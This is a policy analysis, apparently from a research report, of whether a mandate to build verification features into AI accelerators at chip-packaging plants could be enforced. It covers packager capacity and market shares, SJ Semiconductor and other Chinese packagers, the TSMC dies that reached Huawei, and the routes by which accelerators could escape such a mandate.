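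The number of packagers a mandate would have to enroll could change again in 2028. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use Intel's EMIB process for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google to adopt a version of EMIB for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. According to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, DIGITIMES forecasts that Google will ship over 8 million TPUs in 2027, while Nvidia's share of all accelerators will fall to 33.1 percent. If Intel took over packaging for half of 8 million TPUs from TSMC, it would package about 15 percent of a market of 26 million accelerators. TSMC's share would drop to around 70 percent, and covering even 90 percent of the market would take three or four companies.

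### One line of 1,000 wafers a month

One unenrolled line that processes 1,000 interposer wafers a month would have 0.5 to 0.6 percent of world capacity, based on a world capacity of 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026.

The number of accelerators one wafer can supply depends on their size. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a study of AI's electricity use, collects estimates for several generations. One wafer is enough for 29 of Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, 16 of AMD's MI200 series or 12 of its larger MI300 series. Morgan Stanley estimates 14 for Blackwell.

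At 14 per wafer, the line could produce 168,000 Blackwell-sized packages a year before losses. De Vries-Gao conservatively assumes seven per wafer, which would give 84,000, because the packaging process he considered was new and had yield problems in 2024. The DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 imply an average of about ten accelerators for each TSMC wafer, though some of those wafers will carry other products. Packages are getting larger, so a figure between seven and 14 seems reasonable for the next few years.

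At the upper end, the line would make about 1.1 percent of the 15.8 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects will ship worldwide in 2026, enough by itself to bring coverage just below 99 percent. A target of 99.9 percent in 2027 would allow 26,000 uncovered accelerators, which a line could make from about 155 wafers a month. SPIL's early line was at least that size.

A newcomer's line would lose more packages to defects than TSMC, whose yields on very large packages are consistently above 98 percent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Even if only 60 percent of its packages worked, the line would turn out about 100,000 accelerators a year. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would fill one of the very large data centers that the draft treaty's commentary describes.

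A low yield is expensive, though, because a failed package normally ruins its logic dies and memory. A Blackwell accelerator has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. To start 168,000 packages, the line would need 336,000 good dies and 1.34 million stacks, and at 60 percent yield it would waste more than half a million of the stacks. An unenrolled packager would therefore need a large supply of both parts, and inspectors who counted dies and memory might notice the line from the parts it used.

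### Counting plants

The Bureau's list names parent companies and gives no addresses, so it doesn't show how many sites a mandate would have to cover.

TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel, which could all package accelerators in volume, have at least nine sites between them that are relevant or soon will be. TSMC plans to use a new process in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, and in Arizona, and it has other packaging plants in Taiwan. ASE and SPIL have operations in Kaohsiung and central Taiwan. Amkor is expanding in Arizona and at two places in South Korea, and Intel is expanding in New Mexico and Malaysia. A government that needed to enroll five to seven companies might have to inspect 15 to 25 plants, and more if it included every company that only tests chips.

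That is still manageable. If each plant needed six inspectors so that somebody was always present, 20 plants would take 120 people, plus those who check the records. Keeping the list of sites up to date would be harder. ASE alone has many new buildings under way, and an enrolled company could open an accelerator line in a building that inspectors have never seen. To prevent this, a mandate could bind the whole company, including its subsidiaries, and forbid it to package accelerators at any site it hasn't registered.

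The register would also need a unit of capacity other than wafers. TSMC's new process, CoPoS, uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, and so does the Powertech process that AMD's Venice will adopt in the second half of 2027. A rule that set a reporting threshold in wafers a month would miss both.

### Headquarters and location

Several packagers have plants outside their home country, so a rule based on headquarters and one based on location would cover different plants.

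| Plants | Parent company's home | Government that can send inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tongfu's plant in Penang, part-owned by AMD | China | Malaysia |
| Tongfu's plant in Suzhou, part-owned by AMD | China | China |
| JCET's plants in South Korea and Singapore | China | South Korea, Singapore |
| Unisem's plant in Ipoh, under Huatian's control | China | Malaysia |
| Amkor's plant in Shanghai | United States | China |
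| Intel's plant in Chengdu | United States | China |

A plant's ownership doesn't indicate whether it can join logic dies to HBM. But these are established packaging sites with trained staff, and some could take on new work if their owners bought the tools.

The Bureau's list excludes the Chinese-owned plants, which makes sense for a system that relies on a company's word but less sense for a mandate. Malaysia could order Tongfu's Penang plant to install a verification feature and send inspectors to check. If the mandate left the plant off its list, nothing the plant packaged would have the feature. A government that did not trust the parent company would do better to ban the plant from accelerator work and still inspect it.

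Relying on a plant's location to enforce the mandate also has limits, because the Penang plant could stop taking accelerator orders and leave them to its sister plant in Suzhou, where Malaysian inspectors have no authority. AMD couldn't get inspectors into Suzhou either, because its remaining 15 percent stake in the plants doesn't let it decide who may visit.

Foreign-owned plants in China present the opposite problem. The United States could order Amkor not to package unverified accelerators in Shanghai, and Amkor has strong reasons to obey because most of its business is elsewhere. But American inspectors would need China's permission to visit the plant. Without it, the US government would have to rely on Amkor's records or order the company to keep all accelerator work out of China.

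The safest rule would cover a plant if either the plant or its parent company is in a member state. Some plants would then have duties to two governments, which the members would need to coordinate. Only Chinese-owned plants in China or in other countries outside the agreement would not be covered.

### Which governments would have to join

No target could be met without Taiwan, because with TSMC at 85.8 percent in 2027, all other packagers combined could not bring coverage even to 15 percent. Taiwan might also reach 90 percent alone if its law covered the foreign plants of Taiwanese companies, but only if ASE and Powertech together packaged at least 4.2 percent of the world's accelerators.

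The United States is the next most important member. It is home to Amkor and Intel, and it could inspect TSMC's and Amkor's plants in Arizona. Taiwan and the United States together would probably account for more than 90 percent. South Korea would bring in Samsung and provide access to Amkor's plants there. Malaysia matters because Intel and two Chinese-owned packagers have plants there, and Singapore matters because of JCET.

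Malaysia and Singapore may want something in return for allowing inspections. According to 聯合新聞網, both are among five countries for which a recent US rule added license requirements on advanced AI chips. They might be more receptive to inspections if the request came with easier access to those chips.

Whether China has to join depends on how many accelerators its packagers produce. At 2027 volumes, a mandate would miss a target of 99 percent coverage if unenrolled packagers worldwide produced more than 260,000 accelerators. For 99.9 percent the limit is 26,000, so the mandate could realistically reach that target without China only if Chinese packagers made almost no accelerators. Huawei's orders at SJ Semiconductor suggest that they already make some.

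### How quickly a new packager could enter

A list of packagers that is complete today could be out of date within two years. How long a newcomer needs to start packaging AI accelerators depends mostly on what it already has.

The wait for machines sets the minimum time. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, July 2026) reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that lead times had grown from between three and six months to as much as eight. These lead times reflect a shortage, with TSMC ordering in bulk, and could shorten if demand fell.

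A building takes longer, although a company can order machines during construction. ASE, which has built many such plants, allowed a year for the first phase of its Kaohsiung test campus, which is fast. GlobalFoundries, which already knows how to run a wafer factory, agreed in October 2026 to make interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the United States. It expects production to increase in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the agreement.

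Even an experienced packager may need more than two years to expand on a large scale. In November 2026, SPIL signed an agreement with Nvidia to triple its advanced packaging capacity by mid-2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *矽品攜手輝達簽數十億美元合作協議 先進封裝產能2029年中擴增至三倍*. SPIL has customers and trained staff, and Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* reports that it also has billions of dollars from Nvidia. The project is much larger than one line because it covers interposer production and testing as well as assembly. Parts of it may open before mid-2029.

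There is less public evidence on qualification, in which a customer tests whether a packager can make its product reliably. ASE was doing qualification work on its full-process lines in April 2026 and expected growth in the fourth quarter, which suggests that qualification takes at least six months. A new process takes longer. TSMC set up a research line for its new CoPoS process in 2025 and aims to start pilot production in mid-2027. According to TrendForce, full mass production should follow in 2028 or 2029, three to four years after the research line was set up. A newcomer copying an established process would avoid some of that work, but it would have less experience than TSMC.

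These examples suggest rough timelines for three kinds of entrant. A company that already does 2.5D packaging and has space in an existing building could start an accelerator line in 12 to 18 months. If it had to build a plant first, it would need about two to three years. A company with no 2.5D experience would probably need three to five years, and might never reach a yield that a commercial customer would accept. A state that wanted accelerators outside an agreement might accept a much lower yield and start production sooner.

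Under the first of those estimates, a government would have about eight months' notice of a new line if toolmakers reported every order for the machines that bond dies to interposers. It would have much less notice if a packager converted a line that already makes server processors, because the packager would already have the machines and know how to join large dies with them. By the end of 2027, ASE and Amkor should have the most lines of that kind outside TSMC.

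## What Chinese packagers can build

At least one packager in mainland China, SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) in Jiangyin, Jiangsu province, already joins large dies on silicon interposers in volume. It listed its shares in Shanghai in April 2026, which required it to publish details of its processes, finances and risks. Outsiders therefore know more about its 2.5D work than about that of JCET, Tongfu or Huatian, although each of those companies had at least three times its revenue in 2024.

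These documents are for investors and do not cover verification. They are more reliable on revenue than on technology, because the company is assessing its own technology.

### A venture of SMIC and JCET

*核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), written for the Chinese broker Huaan Securities, summarizes the prospectus of SJ Semiconductor. The company began in 2014 as a joint venture of SMIC and JCET. Its first business was bumping, or putting tiny metal contacts on finished wafers, and its first customer was the American chip designer Qualcomm. In 2021 SMIC sold its 55.87 percent stake for $397 million and the company took its present name. No shareholder controls it now. The largest, an investment fund in Wuxi, held 10.89 percent before the listing.

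Some of its skill came from experience its staff gained at foreign packagers, which controls on equipment cannot remove. The chief operating officer was an operations director at Amkor's Shanghai plant until 2014, and the head of one packaging department had worked for both Intel and Amkor in Shanghai.

SJ Semiconductor, the most important Chinese packager, is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its plant and head office are in Jiangsu. A packaging mandate would therefore classify it as Chinese if it went by the location of the plant or head office, but not if it went by place of registration.

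### Five processes for joining dies

盛合晶微's report on the first half of 2026, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), describes several ways of joining dies and how developed each one is. The table shows the five that matter most for accelerators, with sizes in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or 858 square millimeters.

| Process | What connects the dies | Stage in mid-2026 | Limits the company gives |
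|---|---|---|---|
| SmartPoser-Si | Silicon interposer | Large-scale production | Interposer of about 3 reticles; 10 or more dies |
| SmartPoser-RDL | Organic interposer made of thin wiring layers | Small pilot production | Wires 2 micrometers wide; 4 or more dies |
| SmartPoser-BD | Small silicon bridges inside an organic interposer | Full process verified | 6-reticle version developed in early 2026 |
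| SmartPoser-3DIC-BP | Dies stacked with tiny solder bumps | Large-scale production | Bumps 20 micrometers apart or less |
| SmartPoser-3DIC-HB | Dies stacked by hybrid bonding | Full process verified | Contacts 10 micrometers apart or less |

The first process is the Chinese counterpart of TSMC's CoWoS-S. SJ Semiconductor can also mount the result on a package substrate 75 millimeters or more on a side, so it can do both the chip-on-wafer and on-substrate steps. The table gives the number of dies on an interposer but not their type, so it doesn't show how many packages contain HBM.

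The company also probes wafers before packaging and tests finished chips. It is building its own equipment for testing chips that draw up to 1,200 watts, which is in the range of current accelerators. At a company that does all of this, an inspector could follow an accelerator from bare wafer to final test. But the inspector would also depend on that company for the number of good dies, the same problem that arises when wafers go straight from TSMC to ASE.

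SJ Semiconductor could probably install a verification feature if the designer cooperated. A process that places ten dies on one interposer can place an eleventh small one, as long as the designer leaves room and wiring for it. The company also describes its bump-stacking process as a platform for active interposers, which contain transistors as well as wires. A verification circuit could sit in such an interposer and would be harder for an owner to remove than a separate chiplet. The bump-stacking process reached volume production only in the first half of 2026.

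### Is it the only one?

SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) describes itself in its half-year report as one of the earliest and largest mainland producers of silicon-interposer packages. This is a weaker claim than the common one that it is the only mainland company making them at scale.

陈 and 李 cite a more useful figure from the consultancy 灼識咨询, which put SJ Semiconductor's share of mainland 2.5D revenue in 2024 at about 85 percent. Other packagers earned the rest, so "only" is not literally true, but the amount was small. SJ Semiconductor earned 1.96 billion yuan from multi-die packaging services that year, and most of that was 2.5D. If all of it was, the whole mainland market was worth about 2.31 billion yuan and the other packagers shared about 350 million, or just under $50 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Even if JCET had earned all of that 350 million, 2.5D would have made up only about 1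 percent of its revenue.

The market share estimate comes from a prospectus, which is meant to help sell shares, so the company had a reason to prefer a high figure. It is also unclear whether the consultancy counted work at Chinese companies' foreign plants. The estimate is from 2024 and may be out of date, because the business is growing fast and at least one younger Chinese packager now says it can also make 2.5D packages in volume. SJ Semiconductor was probably the only mainland company doing this work on a large scale in 2024, but the drafters of a mandate could not assume that it still is.

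SJ Semiconductor's share of the world 2.5D market in 2024 was reportedly about 8 percent. That would make world 2.5D revenue around $3.4 billion, a little over two-fifths of the $8.2 billion that the prospectus gives for all multi-die packaging. This is plausible, because the larger figure includes simpler packages without an interposer. The 8 percent is a share of revenue, so it is a poor measure of SJ Semiconductor's share of accelerators. It is also unrelated to DIGITIMES's estimate that packagers other than TSMC would handle around 8 percent of high-end accelerators in 2025.

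SJ Semiconductor earned about 1.83 billion yuan, or roughly $250 million, from multi-die packaging in the first half of 2026, while ASE expected $300 million from full-process work in the whole year. The two categories differ, since SJ Semiconductor's figure includes some phone packages and ASE's excludes its much larger on-substrate business for TSMC. Even so, SJ Semiconductor may already do more chip-on-wafer work than ASE, the world's largest OSAT. It is not among the top ten OSATs by revenue, so a government that listed only those ten would miss it.

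### How many wafers

Figures for existing 2.5D capacity are harder to find than those for planned capacity. According to 陈 and 李, the company planned to spend part of its listing proceeds on an 8.4 billion yuan project in Jiangyin that would add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging. A second project would add 4,000 wafers a month for stacked dies. Together, the two projects would match the 20,000 wafers a month that DIGITIMES expects Amkor to reach by the end of 2027, although the 16,000 include packages for phones.

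The company's revenue gives a rough estimate of its current output. It earned 1.69 billion yuan from multi-die packaging services in the first half of 2025, which would equal about 3,900 wafers a month if customers paid an average of $10,000 per wafer, or a little under 2,000 at $20,000. The real price isn't public, and some of the revenue came from phone packages, which are cheaper. But at either price, the company probably processed at least 1,000 interposer wafers a month, and a line of that size could bring world coverage below 99 percent in 2026.

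At ten accelerators per wafer and with no losses, a packager would need about 2,200 wafers a month to make the 260,000 accelerators that a 99 percent target would leave uncovered in 2027. This is about a seventh of the 16,000 wafers a month that the Jiangyin project is meant to add. If the project goes ahead as planned, China will have more than enough interposer capacity to break the target, but it is uncertain whether Chinese designers can get enough logic dies and HBM to fill that capacity.

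The company seems to have had enough work in early 2025. 陈 and 李 write that utilization of its multi-die lines rose in the first half of the year and that this helped lower the cost of each 2.5D package. They give no percentage.

### One customer for most of the revenue

SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) depends unusually heavily on one customer. Its April 2026 listing announcement gives the largest customer's share of revenue in each period. The table compares that share with the growth of multi-die packaging, as reported by 陈 and 李.

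| Period | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Largest customer's share | Multi-die packaging revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.63 | 40.56% | 0.09 |
| 2023 | 3.04 | 68.91% | 0.75 |
| 2024 | 4.71 | 73.45% | 2.08 |
| First half of 2025 | 3.18 | 74.40% | 1.78 |

Press reports identify this customer as Huawei, but the company does not name it in its risk warnings. In the listing announcement, the company says only that its five largest customers are all well known in the industry, and it names no customers in the half-year report's passage on customer concentration. The evidence that the customer is Huawei therefore comes from outside reporting, including DIGITIMES's statement that SJ Semiconductor has orders from Huawei.

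The revenue figures narrow down who the largest customer could be. In the first half of 2025, the other customers together spent about 814 million yuan. Multi-die packaging brought in 1.78 billion, so at least 968 million of that, or 54 percent, must have come from the largest customer. That customer spent 2.36 billion in total, more than all the multi-die revenue, so it must also have bought at least 580 million yuan of other services, such as bumping. A company that designs both accelerators and phone processors would buy this combination, and Huawei designs both. Qualcomm was the first customer, but for bumping, and it is hard to see why it would have needed so much multi-die packaging from 2023 on.

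In the listing announcement, SJ Semiconductor also warns that it could make a loss if its largest customer orders less because of geopolitics or problems elsewhere in the customer's supply chain. The warning fits Huawei, which depends on SMIC for dies and has trouble getting memory, although any packager might write a similar one.

SJ Semiconductor's main customer has considerable power over it. In 2024, after talks with customers, the company lowered its prices to strengthen cooperation with its core customers, and its margin on multi-die packaging services fell from about 28 to 20 percent. If China joined an agreement, adding a verification feature at SJ Semiconductor would in practice depend on the main customer as much as on the packager, because that customer designs the chips and provides most of the revenue. If China stayed out, the packager would have little commercial reason to install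 a feature that its main customer didn't want.

### JCET, Tongfu and Huatian

All three large Chinese OSATs want to do this work. In its listing announcement, 盛合晶微 names them as rivals that are still building up in multi-die packaging. The same passage also names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. A company warning investors about competition has no reason to understate it, so the description is some evidence that none of the three had caught up by early 2026.

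JCET has the most money. Figures in the listing announcement imply that it made a profit of about 1.5 billion yuan in 2024, excluding one-off items, compared with about 190 million at SJ Semiconductor. It knows the field from helping to found SJ Semiconductor, and its work on HBM for CXMT is relevant because stacking memory also requires thin wafers and precise bonding. But the market-share estimate suggests that JCET did little, if any, 2.5D work on accelerators in 2024. Its most concrete plan is a 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai, due in the second half of 2028. Huawei is better documented as a customer of SJ Semiconductor than any accelerator designer is as a customer of JCET.

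Tongfu's main customer is AMD, but TSMC packages AMD's MI300X, so Tongfu's work for AMD isn't evidence that it can attach HBM to an interposer. Its documented link to Huawei dates from 2016, too long ago to be much evidence about accelerators. Like JCET, Tongfu is preparing to stack memory for CXMT. Tongfu's 2024 profit was about 620 million yuan on the same measure.

Huatian seems the least likely of the three to package many accelerators soon. Despite fast growth, it made only about 33 million yuan in 2024 excluding one-off items, and a 2.5D line costs billions. But it could still borrow or raise money from the state, and its net assets of 16.7 billion yuan are larger than Tongfu's, so one year of weak profit doesn't rule it out.

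These companies' current output matters less to a mandate than how quickly they could start packaging AI accelerators. Each has trained staff, working plants and customers in China, though those with little 2.5D experience might still need several years. But an agreement that named SJ Semiconductor as the only relevant packager in China could be out of date before inspectors finish their first round of visits.

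### New plants

Chinese packagers reportedly announced nearly ten projects between May and July 2026, worth about 40 billion yuan in total. 盛合晶微's half-year report gives the details of the two largest known ones, which account for half of the money:

- On May 12, SJ Semiconductor began building a 9.8 billion yuan plant in Jiangyin. It will expand all three of the company's businesses, so only part of it will be for 2.5D packaging.
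- On June 29, it began a 10 billion yuan plant in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, which is to stack dies in volume.

JCET's Shanghai plant accounts for another 7.8 billion, leaving around 12 billion for all the others.

These totals are large for China but not for the industry. Forty billion yuan is about $5.6 billion, or about half of the $11.5 billion that ASE plans to invest in 2026 alone. The Chinese projects will also take years. SJ Semiconductor spent 4.37 billion yuan on plant, equipment and similar assets in 2024, its highest annual total up to then. At that rate, the two new projects would take four and a half years, even if it spent nothing on the projects it had already planned. It says it will invest in the Lingang plant as construction progresses and that the final amount may change.

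Money may not be the main obstacle. The listing raised 4.78 billion yuan after costs, and the company had 9.3 billion yuan in cash at the end of June. Investors paid almost 196 times its 2024 earnings per share, about twice the average for comparable Chinese companies. Because it can raise money on those terms, the company can afford to build before it has orders.

盛合晶微 also has a strategic reason to build. In its half-year report, the company describes multi-die packaging as the most practical way for China to make powerful chips with domestic technology while Chinese foundries can't get the equipment to advance. It also expects Chinese designers to prefer domestic packagers for security of supply. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about Huawei, whose planned chips improve mostly through packaging. If both are right, Chinese demand for 2.5D packaging will grow for as long as export controls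 hold back Chinese foundries.

### Slower growth in 2026

The results for the first half of 2026 don't suggest that the company urgently needs 20 billion yuan of new plants. Revenue rose 7.2 percent from a year earlier. Bumping and wafer testing grew 13.6 percent, but multi-die packaging, the reason for most of the new capacity, grew only 2.6 percent. That business had almost tripled in 2024.

The rest of the world was growing much faster. The half-year report cites a forecast by the research firm Yole that the market for 2.5D and stacked packages will grow 21 percent a year from 2025 to 2031. If a company has 8 percent of a market that grows 21 percent in a year, and its own sales grow 2.6 percent, its share falls below 7 percent.

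One explanation is that the company had more capacity than orders. New equipment went into service during the half-year, and the company attributes part of a 9.8 percent rise in operating costs to the depreciation and labor costs of new capacity. It warns in both of its 2026 documents that new lines might be hard to fill. In the listing announcement, it adds that if the industry builds too much, prices could fall and the company could make a loss. Listed companies have to include such warnings, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the company's figures are consistent with them.

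Another is that it had orders it couldn't fill. 盛合晶微's half-year report says that core materials for multi-die packaging were in short supply in China, without naming them. Its customers may also have lacked dies or memory to send it.

Or SJ Semiconductor may have packaged many more chips than its revenue suggests. According to 陈 and 李, customers in early 2025 were supplying a growing share of the costly materials themselves, including silicon interposers. When a customer supplies the interposer, SJ Semiconductor doesn't buy it or charge for it. If the trend continued, the number of packages could have grown considerably while revenue stayed almost flat. An estimate of Chinese accelerator output based on the company's accounts would then miss that growth.

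The explanations have different consequences for a mandate. Idle lines in Jiangyin would let Chinese accelerator output rise quickly once more dies and memory arrived, without the construction or equipment orders that might warn outsiders. A shortage of packaging materials would slow that rise. Monthly figures for wafers started would show which explanation is right. Investors rarely see those figures, but inspectors could ask for them.

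### How far behind TSMC and ASE

SJ Semiconductor says its silicon-interposer process is of the same generation as those of the world's leading companies, but its own numbers support a more modest claim.

The first difference is size. The largest interposer it lists for its volume process is about 3 reticles, or 2,570 square millimeters, while TSMC makes packages of 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 square millimeters. Two logic dies of the maximum size, 858 square millimeters each, would take up two-thirds of a 3-reticle interposer and leave 858 square millimeters for memory. If an HBM stack covers 110 square millimeters, six would fit with some space between them, but eight would not, because they need 880 square millimeters. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight stacks, so a Chinese accelerator on this process would need smaller dies or less memory.

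That limits performance but does not prevent firms from making accelerators. A designer can put less into each package and connect more packages in the data center, although the resulting system uses more power and runs more slowly.

The 6-reticle process would remove most of the difference in size. It uses silicon bridges, like TSMC's CoWoS-L, and the company says it met its development goals in the first half of 2026. The process had not reached volume production by then. Of the four related research projects, one was in pilot production and the others were in development or testing. TSMC's own packaging will also have advanced by the time the process is ready.

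Yield is harder to compare because the half-year report's description of SJ Semiconductor's processes gives no yield figure to compare with TSMC's 98 percent or more. Profit is only weak evidence of yield. The margin on multi-die packaging rose to about 31 percent in the first half of 2025, which would be surprising if a large share of packages failed. But customers supply the wafers and pay a processing fee, so depending on the contract, they may bear the loss of the dies and memory in a failed package. A packager can then be profitable at a yield that is expensive for its customer. Huawei might accept that if it had no alternative, but with memory scarce, every ruined package would reduce its output.

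SJ Semiconductor seems to be behind in hybrid bonding, judging by its own descriptions: it calls its work on silicon interposers leading in the industry, but its work on both kinds of stacking leading only within China. Hybrid bonding becomes necessary when contacts are less than about 10 micrometers apart, because solder bumps can't be made much smaller. The company has verified the full process but was still testing its electrical performance and reliability in mid-2026. Half of its research project budget goes to hybrid bonding and silicon bridges, which suggests that it expects the largest gains there.

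An accelerator with HBM beside its logic dies doesn't need hybrid bonding, so this gap matters more for later generations than for China's current ability to make accelerators outside a mandate.

SJ Semiconductor is closer to ASE. In 2026, ASE had apparently not used its full-process lines for AI accelerators, while SJ Semiconductor appears to have packaged them for Huawei. ASE has far more money and customers, and should have much more capacity by the end of 2027. It would probably overtake SJ Semiconductor quickly if Nvidia or AMD sent it accelerators. But by 2026, China had a working substitute for CoWoS, though its packages were smaller and its yield was unknown.

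### Foreign tools and materials

The United States put SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) on its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need a license to sell it goods that fall under US export controls. The company warns in its half-year report that production could suffer if suppliers stopped getting licenses and Chinese substitutes came too slowly.

The company built 2.5D lines despite the listing. It spent more than 10 billion yuan on plant, equipment and similar assets between 2022 and 2024, and its annual multi-die revenue grew from 86 million to 2.08 billion yuan. Most of that spending came before the United States added advanced packaging equipment to its country-wide restrictions in December 2024, so it reflects what the company could do under the older rules. The company's investment hardly slowed in the first half of 2025, when it spent another 2.1 billion yuan, though some of those payments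 may have been for machines ordered months earlier.

The company still seems to buy from abroad, since it settles its trade in dollars, yen and euros as well as yuan. A packager that works mostly for Chinese designers has little obvious reason to earn yen or euros, so these payments are probably for equipment and materials.

The company's plans for replacing foreign suppliers show that it still depends on some foreign technology. One group of research projects, with a budget of 80 million yuan, tests Chinese equipment and materials. The equipment named is for grinding and cutting wafers, and some of it was in pilot production by mid-2026, as were tests of Chinese materials for silicon-interposer packages. A broader project to identify which foreign technologies the company can't yet replace, and to set up warnings of supply problems, was still at an earlier stage.

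The descriptions contain much less about the machines that place dies on an interposer. US controls don't cover the bonding machines on Epoch AI's list, so Chinese companies may have felt less urgency about those machines. But an interposer needs vertical connections, as stacked dies do, and the controls cover some of the machines that make these connections. If the controlled machines became hard to replace, China's output of new interposers might decline before its ability to join dies did.

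Customers supply some of the interposers that SJ Semiconductor uses, so another factory may make some of the interposers for Chinese accelerators. Enforcing a mandate that relied on a verification circuit in the interposer would require finding that factory, which the public documents do not identify.

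## Whether the route through Chinese packagers can be closed

China's chip industry could produce accelerators without the required feature in three ways. A Chinese packager could join dies from a foreign foundry to memory, a Chinese foundry could send its dies to a packager abroad, or the dies could be both made and packaged in China. Different companies and governments could stop production in each case.

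| Dies made | Packaged | Who could stop an accelerator without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | In China | The foundry and its government, by not shipping the dies |
| In China | Abroad | The packager and its government, by not packaging them |
| In China | In China | The Chinese government. Others can only restrict memory, machines and materials |

US export controls push production toward the last row. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the controls bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's, so these firms have to use factories in China. The November 2026 export rule also restricts rented computing power. According to National Law Review, it requires a license for chips bound for a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the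 limit is roughly 760 H100s. Chinese firms that can't rent more than that abroad have another reason to buy accelerators made in China, where no foreign company can check for a verification feature.

### Foreign dies packaged in China

This has already happened on a large scale. Companies acting for Huawei ordered dies for its Ascend 910B accelerator from TSMC, which shipped them to China. Huawei's later 910C puts two of these dies in one package with HBM. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives more than 3 million, but that figure covers dies for Chinese firms' AI work in general, so some may have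 gone to other designers.

| Source | Dies | 910C packages at two dies each | Working packages if 75% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| IFP (all Chinese firms) | 3 million | 1.5 million | 1.13 million |

Huawei also sold many 910Bs, which have one die each, so the real number of accelerators was probably higher and their average performance lower.

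The 75 percent in the last column is a yield from CSIS, whose industry sources said that roughly that share of 910Cs survived packaging. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), which cites a Taiwanese news agency as well as CSIS, reports that about 75 percent of the 910Cs had completed packaging. An inspector would draw very different conclusions from the two versions. If 250,000 out of a million packages are unfinished, half a million good dies are in storage somewhere, but if 250,000 have failed, those dies are scrap, along with up to 2 million HBM stacks.

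Losses this high also make it easy to hide accelerators. A packager that starts a million packages, loses 15 percent and reports a loss of 25 percent has 100,000 working accelerators that aren't in any record. Inspectors would have to count the failed packages and see them destroyed.

CSIS cites an assessment that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a model. On that measure, 750,000 910Cs are equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. They are less useful for training, and DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly found them unattractive for that purpose.

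#### What an enrolled foundry would have caught

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* credits the discovery to TSMC and TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they are made. TSMC then stopped shipping to Huawei's proxies and began an internal investigation, but Huawei already had the dies.

Under a rule that foundries may send accelerator dies only to enrolled packagers, TSMC would have had to ask where the dies were going before it shipped them. It would have had to refuse to ship to an unenrolled Chinese packager. If the customer had named an enrolled packager, that company would have seen two large dies and eight memory stacks going into each package, and it would have had to install the feature.

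TSMC would also have had to recognize the dies as parts of an accelerator, whatever the customer called them. Their size was a strong clue. According to CSIS, a 910B die measures 665.61 square millimeters, more than three-quarters of the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. A die of that size has over 30 billion transistors if the process fits more than about 45 million into a square millimeter, and 7-nanometer processes fit far more, so no packager could honestly have vouched for it under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule. The order was also large. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so 2 million dies would take about 25,000 wafers even if every die worked.

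Customers and packagers could still deceive an enrolled foundry. CSIS warns that a designer on the US list of approved companies might be tempted to order dies for Huawei. A packager outside China could accept dies, report some as defective and sell those. The foundry's checks might not cover other chips that Huawei needs. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that TSMC was still making network switches and server processors for Huawei through shell companies. A packaging mandate for accelerators would not cover those chips, even though every wafer that Huawei gets from TSMC frees one at SMIC for Ascend dies.

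These gaps would let some dies through, but probably not 2 million from a single customer. A mandate could cut off foreign dies more thoroughly than any other part of the Chinese supply without China's consent, because TSMC makes nearly all of them and has a lot to lose.

### Chinese dies packaged abroad

There is little public evidence that Chinese designers send accelerator dies from SMIC to foreign packagers in volume. They can use SJ Semiconductor in China, and to use a foreign packager they would have to get the dies out of China and the finished accelerators back in.

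Chinese chip designers might try to have their dies packaged abroad to get advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't legally sell it to China, but they can deliver it to a packager in Malaysia or South Korea.

Under a packaging mandate, a foreign packager would have to install the verification feature or turn down the order. Its government could inspect the plant, and the memory maker would have a record of the HBM it delivered there. The mandate would be hardest to enforce at Chinese-owned plants in countries that haven't joined it, and at packagers so small that no one has enrolled them.

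Current US law already discourages such orders. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of US controls on advanced chips made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, explains its stricter treatment of foundries and packagers as a way to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. A packager that accepted SMIC's most advanced dies would take a further risk, since CSIS considers SMIC's production of 7-nanometer chips on American machines illegal under US rules.

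In the rule, the Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements for them. Members of a packaging mandate could put similar pressure on a country that hosted an unenrolled packager.

### Chinese dies packaged in China

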